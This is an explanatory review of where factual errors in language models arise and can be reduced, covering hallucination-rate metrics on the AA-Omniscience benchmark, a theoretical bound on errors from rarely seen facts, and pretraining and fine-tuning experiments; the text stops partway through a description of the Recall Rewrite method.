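# Where to fix factual errors in language models: training, retrieval or checking afterwards

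## Factual errors and the places where they can be fixed

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up anything from drug doses to the dates of battles, and some of the answers are wrong. Researchers use the word hallucination (some prefer confabulation) for a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the model's knowledge or sources do not support. Examples include an invented court case and a physical constant that is off by a few units, and readers can't detect either from the tone of the text.

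Developers and researchers have tried to reduce these errors at almost every point between gathering the training text and someone reading an answer. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes by whether they arise in the training data, in the training itself, or at inference, when the model generates its answer. Their scheme rests on only 30 studies, and they warn that the categories overlap, since incomplete data can combine with an unstable way of choosing words at inference and make errors worse. For deciding where to put effort, it helps to look instead at the five layers where one can intervene: pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval, self-checking and external verification.

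### One question on its way to a reader

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge test at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Their paper, *AA-Omniscience*, illustrates the test's grading with a question about coal coke, the fuel of blast furnaces. The question is how much heat a short ton of coke yields, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. This is a suitable example because very few people know the number, but anyone can look it up.

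If a model encounters the number at all, it first does so in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A fact stored in the weights is parametric knowledge, which the model can state without looking anything up. Fine-tuning comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers; in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning strongly influences whether a model that is unsure about coke names a figure anyway or abstains, which means declining to answer.

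A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, while retrieval, self-checking and external verification work on each answer before the reader sees it. Retrieval finds documents on the web or in a private collection and gives them to the model. For a question about fuel, it might fetch an energy agency's table of heating values. In self-checking, the model checks its own output, for instance by answering the same question ten times to see whether the figures agree. In external verification, a verifier, which can be a separate program, model or person, judges whether the evidence supports the draft.

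### Five routes to the same wrong number

Jackson and colleagues give 28.0 as an example of an incorrect answer. An error like this could have any of several different causes.

The model may never have learned the figure. Perhaps the training text had no table of heating values, or only one copy among trillions of words. Some facts will always be too rare for a model to learn. Better pretraining data can fill a particular gap, and retrieval can supply the number when someone asks.

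The model may instead have learned the figure but failed to recall it. In that case the weights hold 24.8, and a differently worded question would have brought it out. Retrieval helps here too, because a model that can read the table doesn't need to remember the figure. Changes to pretraining and fine-tuning may make stored facts easier to recall, and self-checking sometimes recovers a fact that the first attempt missed. A single answer doesn't show whether the model never learned a fact or failed to recall it, so telling the two apart requires questioning the same model repeatedly.

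Neither gap produces a false statement by itself, because a model that lacks the number can abstain. The 28.0 appears when the model guesses instead, a tendency that is mostly best addressed in fine-tuning. In its post launching the *AA-Omniscience* test (2025), Artificial Analysis blamed the usual way of grading, which gives developers an incentive to build models that attempt every question because correct answers earn credit and wrong ones carry no penalty. Self-checking can catch some guesses, because a guessed figure often changes from one attempt to the next. A verifier can also catch a guess that stays the same, if it has evidence to compare it with.

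When a product uses retrieval, the search may return nothing or the wrong document, such as the table for a different fuel. The direct remedies are better search and a better document collection, and fine-tuning can teach a model to report that the documents do not contain the answer. A verifier helps only if it uses an independent source, because one that checks against the same wrong table will miss the error. Pretraining also matters, since a model needs some knowledge to search properly. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that hasn't learned this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

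Finally, the model may misreport correct documents, for example by copying from the wrong row of a table or citing the table for something it does not contain. Retrieving more documents does little to fix this. Training the model to stick to its sources can help, and so can a verifier that compares the answer with the source. This check is relatively manageable because the evidence has already been retrieved.

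### What a hallucination rate divides by

It is hard to tell from published hallucination rates how often these errors happen. On the first version of AA-Omniscience alone, the rates ranged from 1% to 94%. Much of the confusion comes from the choice of denominator.

The test works as follows. A model gets a short factual question from a field such as law, health or software engineering, with no documents and no tools. The instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues compute three figures from the counts:

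- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate therefore leaves out every question that the model got right. It measures what a model does when it doesn't have the correct answer, not the chance that its next answer will be false. Estimating that chance requires the error rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all answers checked (all 1,000 responses in the example below). It is also necessary to know the coverage, which is the share of questions that the system answers at all.

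In a hypothetical example with no partly correct answers, two models each take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A gets 68% right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, while Model B gets 50% right and has a hallucination rate of 20%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 500 |
| Wrong | 160 | 100 |
| Abstained | 160 | 400 |
| Coverage | 84% | 60% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 16% | 10% |
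| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 19% | 17% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 20% |
| Net score | 52 | 40 |

Among the answers each model gives, the share that are wrong is nearly the same, 19% for model A and 17% for model B. A headline writer could still truthfully put A's hallucination rate at two and a half times B's.

Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Model A scores 680 − 160*k* and model B scores 500 − 100*k*, so they tie at *k* = 3. Model A does better below that point, where its extra correct answers outweigh its extra errors, and model B does better above it. The value of *k* is about zero in a pub quiz but may be very large for a drug dose. Once *k* passes 5, both models score below a program that always abstains.

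Setting *k* to 1 in the net score is a choice. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model refusing every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 at launch. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* combines the same results differently in a composite index of model ability, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. By that formula, model A gets 9.3 of the 15 available points and model B gets 9.0, so model A's clear lead in net score almost disappears.

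In tests of long answers, such as biographies or medical explanations, graders break each answer into atomic claims, which are single statements they can check one by one. They then divide the number of unsupported claims by the number checked. If a model writes ten answers of twenty claims each, and every answer contains one false claim, the rate is 5% by claims and 100% by answers. A model can also lower its claim-level rate by saying less or by adding safe, obvious statements. For long answers, coverage therefore means the amount of correct information the reader still gets.

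These differences mislead careful readers. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described the Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reported an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. That is impossible, because the two shares would add up to 142%. Under the real definition, the 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 40% of the whole test. Subtracting that from 54% gives its published net score of 13, to within rounding. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) included the summary that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than the open model GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. Those rates would mean three times as many false answers only if both models had failed to answer the same number of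 questions correctly.

### Where the leading models stand

When the test came out in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right.

Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Removing questions that had become too easy or were already public lowered models' scores by 2 points on average (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so an easier test does not explain the rise. The leaders below come from the benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood between 28 October and 17 November 2026.

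| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra-high effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The accuracy ranking had changed by 17 November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, without giving percentages. It put the hallucination rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Even one of the most accurate models available therefore answers wrongly more than half the time when it lacks the correct answer.

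The widely available figure of 4.2% for Carbon, from Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026), disagrees with the benchmark page, which lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Argon. Voss most likely attached Argon's number to Carbon. Voss may instead have calculated the rate over all questions, since Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it was wrong on roughly 4.5% of them, though rounding does not fully explain the difference between 4.5% and 4.2%. Either way, the benchmark's 11% is the figure to use.

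Applied to the leaders, the same arithmetic gives Carbon an accuracy of about 59%. Fable 5.1, with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about seventeen more wrong ones. It is better only for users for whom a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

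Models have climbed this table both by knowing more and by guessing less. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the first version of the test in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its gain mainly to higher accuracy and noted that accuracy rises with size among models with public weights, which points to pretraining. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) named lower hallucination as one of the drivers of that model's rise on the composite index. This seems more likely to come from fine-tuning, although benchmark scores alone cannot show what Google changed. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On the earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

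All these results come from models answering from memory, on questions that the test's makers filtered for difficulty. They reflect gaps in what a model learned or can recall, and its readiness to guess. A chatbot with a search engine may do far better on the coke question than its Omniscience score suggests, but it may also find the wrong table or misread the right one, errors that a test without documents cannot detect.

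## Pretraining: which facts a model learns and can recall

When a model without documents gives 28.0 as the heating value of coke, either it never stored the correct figure in its weights or it failed to recall it. Researchers have proved a theorem about facts that models never store, and have run experiments that distinguish these from facts that models store but cannot recall. The two problems call for different changes to pretraining.

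### Why clean training text is not enough

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that training a model on text free of false statements would not stop it from making them. Their argument reduces writing to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Every plausible statement on a subject is either valid or an error. In a hypothetical test, half the statements come from the training text, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to mark each statement as valid or not.

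Any language model can take this exam without further training, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The theorem then ties its exam result to what it writes:

- error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the exam − |V|/|E| − δ

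The factor of two comes from the exam's weighting. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error at least twice as often as the error appears on the exam.

The model can also wrongly reject a true statement by giving it too low a probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also falls below the threshold. True statements can account for very little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must be errors.

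A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, in which the statements above the threshold have about the same total probability in the model's output as in the training text. The gap between these two totals is δ. Pretraining tends to close this gap because, while it exists, scaling all the high probabilities up or down together would improve the model's predictions.

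### From the exam to birthdays

This inequality matters only where the exam is hard. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can judge it well and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no basis for judging one that its training text never mentions. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a thought experiment. The correct date could just as well be drawn after training ends, since the model would come out the same. On average, the model then gets half of the exam's weight on that birthday wrong, whatever its verdicts are, and the inequality doubles that half to one. A calibrated model's error rate is therefore at least about as large as the share of questions that concern facts it never saw.

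Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share. Someone recording birds might find that a fifth of all sightings are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about a fifth as well. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (Strictly, the 20% is a share of all mentions, so a celebrity's birthday counts once for every time it appears.)

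The proof holds even if a model remembers every birthday it has seen, including those it read only once. The errors occur for people whose birthdays are absent from the training data, and the number of birthdays that appear only once indicates how many such people there are.

The full bound for *N* training examples holds with a probability of at least 99%:

- error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

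For a birthday, |E| is 364, the number of wrong dates, so 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with *N* is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. With δ at zero, the birthday example's 20% therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate of about 8% for the smaller dataset and 18% for the larger. A calibrated model can come close to this bound. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises everything it sees and guesses evenly about the rest, and its error rate with the larger dataset is at most about 20%.

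### Where the bound stops

The birthday result assumes that facts are random and independent of each other, that each can be written in only one way, and that the training examples pair questions with answers in the same mix that users will ask for. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last assumption is unrealistic, and expect even more errors where it fails. Independence is probably the more important restriction, because many real facts have some pattern. For example, a model that has learned the heating value of coal can at least narrow down that of coke.

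More importantly, the bound constrains only calibrated models, which in practice means models fresh from pretraining. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors and has a very large δ. Later training can move a model partway toward this behavior, so the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a product. Kalai and colleagues argue that a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, and they attribute the persistence of hallucination largely to benchmarks that reward guessing. Adding examples of abstention to the pretraining text would not remove the lower bound, because a calibrated model abstains as often as the writers did, and the writers' gaps in knowledge differ from the model's.

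Models also make errors about facts that appear often in their training data. Academic references turn up repeatedly in CVs, on personal web pages and in other papers, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. An extreme case of a model's design causing errors is the trigram model, an old design that picks each word based only on the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about men and women are equally common, it errs on them at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

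### Testing the link on invented and simplified facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each word from the one before it, on film facts consisting of an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. When every fact was seen only once, a perfectly calibrated model would have had a hallucination rate of 100%. The observed 50% is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose with the share of one-off facts.

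They then held that share fixed and repeated some of the training examples. Repeating 312 of them, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some settings. Repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and produces fewer combinations it has barely seen. It also makes the model less well calibrated. Repeating every example returns the hallucination rate to its original level, because the proportions are then unchanged.

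Repeating training examples is less useful for answering specific questions than the drop in hallucination suggests. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in free generation, where the model chooses what to write about and can lower its hallucination rate by returning to a small set of safe facts. When they fine-tuned larger models on 10,000 invented biographies, they also tested recall of particular details. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, but accuracy on those details stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving.

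The results also depended on the type of model. Late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Most chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, not T5's. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports only a modest drop in hallucination in a version of the bigram experiment with made-up facts about people, foods and places. The drop did not grow steadily with the number of repeated examples.

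The link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in training data therefore has better support than the proposed remedy. But the evidence for the link comes from synthetic or highly simplified data, and none of these experiments involved pretraining a large model on ordinary text. The listed reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper were Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original version of the bound.

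### Facts that are stored but out of reach

For well-documented facts, missing knowledge is no longer the main problem in the best models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The test for whether a model stores a fact shows it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears, then has it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as stored if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct. The recall test removes the passage and asks four questions: two wordings of a question in the same direction as the source (where did Oasis first play?) and two wordings of the reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).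 A model recalls the fact only if it passes all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before the answer. With thinking, the failures fall to 11–12%. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model stores but cannot recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it does not store. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what is already in its weights, and only occasionally lets it work out or guess something new.

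Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro stores 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalls 63.3% of the facts it stores from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. Larger models mainly store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut the share of facts that were neither stored nor known from 85% to 23%. The share stored but not recalled rose, peaking at 33% even with thinking.

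The gap between storage and recall is partly due to the definitions, since storage requires passing one test out of two and recall requires passing four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 99% of facts and recall only 66%, even though storing and recalling were equally easy for it. But the definitions don't explain why the gap is so much wider for rare facts, or why thinking helps so much more with stored ones. Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were harder for nearly all the models to answer, but no harder when the correct answer appeared among multiple choices, so the models could recognise a connection that they failed to produce.

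The 95–98% figure applies to Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. It is not a reliable guide to the specialised questions in AA-Omniscience, where models may lack many more of the facts altogether.

### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when there is nothing to work out, as in a question about a birthday. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with thinking switched on and off, allowing up to 100 attempts per question. Thinking increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it, and produced correct answers that were practically unreachable without it.

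Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about entities. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the meaningless filler seems to provide most of the gain for a single attempt. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and then declined.

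The content of the thoughts matters more when the model makes many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without thinking, but correctly after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such related facts from the model's thoughts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement from thinking.

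Recalling related facts can also mislead a model, because it may invent them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the model's thoughts was true, against 26.4% when at least one was false. For the entity questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both false thoughts and false answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The gap remained but was apparently smaller.

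In a simulation, keeping only the attempts whose reasoning contained facts, all of them correct, raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Checking those facts required web search, and a product with web search could look up the answer directly. The finding may be more useful to developers, who could reward correct intermediate facts during training. Models' reasoning about facts seems to have room to improve. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the question improved the recall of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The same cue did not improve the tested models' performance on mathematics, which suggests that their training had taught them to reason better about mathematics than about facts.

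### Changing what a model reads and what it is rewarded for

Showing a model a fact more often can help it learn the fact, but repeating the same text does little. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study material. The model proposed ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline or making up quiz questions. It then applied each strategy separately, and the resulting texts became training data.

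Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using 3,449 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and the Wikipedia pages that answer them. Without further training, the model got 7% right. Training on the pages themselves raised this to 16%, on paraphrases to 26%, on generated questions and answers to 48%, and on Active Reading texts to 66%. The base model also scored 66% when given the right page, while a larger model given the page scored 91%. The generated questions and answers contained the tested facts slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did, so coverage cannot explain why Active Reading did better. Lin and colleagues credit the greater variety of its texts.

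Those pages were only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and the model recalled fewer of their facts when the researchers added other pages. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. A much higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored the lost accuracy.

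With this recipe, the team trained WikiExpert-8B on 1 trillion tokens of study material covering 6 million Wikipedia articles. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA benchmark was 23.5%, up from 7.3% and above the 17.1% of a Llama model fifty times its size. Even if all its correct answers were to the 3,449 Wikipedia questions, it would have answered under 30% of those correctly, compared with 66% for the model that studied only the relevant pages. These accuracy figures also do not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

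In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the training text mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red. Their method collects the wrong answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, then trains it to prefer the correct answer to each of them while continuing ordinary next-word prediction training. In Qwen3-4B, preference training alone lowered accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions with many obscure subjects, from 13% to 10%, while combining it with next-word prediction raised accuracy to 38%.

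The training used the benchmark's own facts, so the result shows that a model can learn facts it is trained on, not that it becomes more truthful about others. The same 4-billion-weight model also scored lower on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, falling from 71.8% to 66.1%, although Liu and colleagues describe overall performance as not noticeably worse.

Meta's self-improving pretraining changes the training objective. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), the model writes 16 continuations of a passage, each 128 tokens long, rather than only predicting the next token. A stronger, finished model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores them for factual errors, using the original continuation as a reference, and for general quality. Training then makes the best continuation more likely and the worst less likely. After 2,000 steps of continued pretraining, the average factuality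 score of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion weights rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. The paper's experiments with training from scratch targeted safety, not factuality.

The average behind the 36.2% includes comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the original model scores 50 by design, so the figure does not mean 36.2% fewer false statements. The judge in most of the tests was again GPT-OSS-120B, so a model that had learned this judge's preferences would score well even if it had not become more accurate. TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, avoids this problem. On its single-answer version, the score rose from 22.4 to 27.7, a smaller but more trustworthy improvement.

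The following table compares each method with ordinary further training on the same text or facts. The tests differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and test | Before | After ordinary training | After the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Reading, 8 billion weights, SimpleQA questions on studied pages (Lin and colleagues) | 7.4% | 15.9% | 66.3% |
| PretrainRL, 8 billion weights, PopQA (Liu and colleagues) | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
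| Self-improving pretraining, 1.4 billion weights, average factuality score (Tan and colleagues) | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

Ordinary training accounts for more than two-thirds of PretrainRL's improvement. Of the three methods, Active Reading has the strongest case for teaching a model a chosen body of knowledge, and only self-improving pretraining aims at factual writing in general. All three used models far smaller than today's leading ones, which already store much more knowledge.

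### New, private and rare facts

Better pretraining cannot teach a model some facts, most obviously those that arise after the developer collects the training text. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles about AI topics, many of which did not exist before 2020, and checked the atomic claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 28% of the claims from GPT-2 XL, whose training text ends in 2019, and 52% of those from the newer and slightly smaller Gemma 3 1B. The two models differ in several ways besides the age of their training text. But no model can recall a product launch that happened after its training, even though it can still write a fluent article about one.

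A hospital's private records are not in public training text, and adding them would risk the model repeating them to strangers. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise during training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. It also makes facts that appear in only a few places harder to learn. Google pretrained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model, this way. On recent science articles, 40% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL, which predates the articles, did as well as VaultGemma.

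Ramesh and colleagues also trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts, adding varying amounts of noise to protect privacy. Under the stricter privacy settings, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in training. The noise spread the private models' probability over more possible words, and they gave false details in place of the facts they had not learned.

Pretraining can help with rare public facts, such as the heating value of coke, if the developer knows in advance which documents matter. A developer could train a model on the right table in a dozen different forms, but would have to do the same for millions of other tables, and the results for Wikipedia suggest that each fact would then be harder to recall. For most deployers, it makes more sense to let the model look the number up.

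## Fine-tuning on example answers

People or other models write the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. They can look things up, so their answers often contain facts that the model being fine-tuned did not learn in pretraining.

### How imitation can teach guessing

Suppose one example pairs a question about the heating value of coke with the answer 24.8. A base model that can recall the figure learns to put it into an answer. If it can't, training still rewards it for producing 24.8. With enough repetition it may memorise that number, but it more easily learns to answer questions of this type with a confident figure to one decimal place. When a user later asks about peat, the model produces such a figure even if it can't recall the correct one.

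Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call this an intelligent "blind guess" in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the correct answer to questions unfamiliar to the base model was B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the fine-tuned model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

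The next experiment used trivia questions with free-form answers. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. Replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know" made the model give that answer to unfamiliar test questions instead. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" answers to random training questions made the model abstain about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The "I don't know" examples therefore have to match the gaps in that particular model's knowledge.

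### The controlled test from 2024

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts the base model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples as prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if all 170 were wrong. They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with different shares of unknown facts.

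The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A simple formula fits the results well:

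- test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

When the training set contained only facts the base model didn't know, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. The model answered every question, so the fall in accuracy means an equal rise in wrong answers. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

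Fine-tuning on facts that the base model got right only some of the time gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for fine-tuning on facts that it always got right. The difference came mostly from the model getting better at producing other facts of the first kind.

Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the examples were unknown and relabelled those examples "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and correct answers from 43% to about 36%.

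### Guessing or forgetting

A habit of guessing does not easily explain the drop from 95.6% to 55.8% by itself, because the model had no need to guess on those questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that new facts do harm mainly by interfering with stored ones. They reproduced the effect in newer models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with a loss of about 15 points on facts that the base model knew.

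To separate the two explanations, the researchers taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets train the model to assert things it did not know before, so if a habit of guessing were the cause, both should lower accuracy equally. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the names and at most 4 for the codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model could misplace a real city like Milan.

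The remedy tested, self-distillation, starts with one pass of training on known facts. The developer saves a copy of the model, then trains the model on the new facts while penalising it for departing from the copy's output probabilities. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a more typical set of instructions and answers, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7.

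Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model already knew, while the guessing in Kang's experiments appeared on unfamiliar questions. Both accounts can therefore be right, and a developer has to deal with both forgetting and guessing. Stopping early avoids most of the forgetting, but it may not prevent guessing in long answers. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B for only three passes on detailed human answers full of obscure facts. With ten times as much of this data, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. When they first removed the claims the base model was least sure of, adding data made the model more truthful but less helpful.

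### Four ways to decide what a base model knows

The natural remedy for guessing is to limit example answers to facts already in the base model. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this on the same 3,468 questions and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on the base model's own answers to factual questions and assumes the model knows everything it writes. It keeps human-written answers for other requests, such as stories. The idea came from a surprising result with Llama 2 7B. The model wrote more accurate biographies when it could consult documents, but training it on those biographies made it less accurate than training it on ones it had written from memory. FLAME's weakness is that the base model also makes things up, and the method then trains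 on those errors.

Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's own answer and prompts the model to expand it. It then checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps those that the evidence supports. A second model, GPT-4o mini, turns these claims into a new answer.

UNITcut, from Wu and colleagues, takes the human answer, estimates the base model's confidence in each claim, and removes the least confident quarter of claims. For the claim that someone was born in Oslo, suppose the model gives 30% probability to Oslo, 50% to other cities, and 20% to words that neither agree nor conflict with the claim. UNITcut ignores the last group and scores the word at 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 0.375. It then multiplies the scores of all the words to get the confidence in the claim. This takes little compute, but the result depends on how the writer phrased the claim.

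Recall Rewrite also starts from the human answer, but it questions the base model about each claim:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into atomic claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions. These always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
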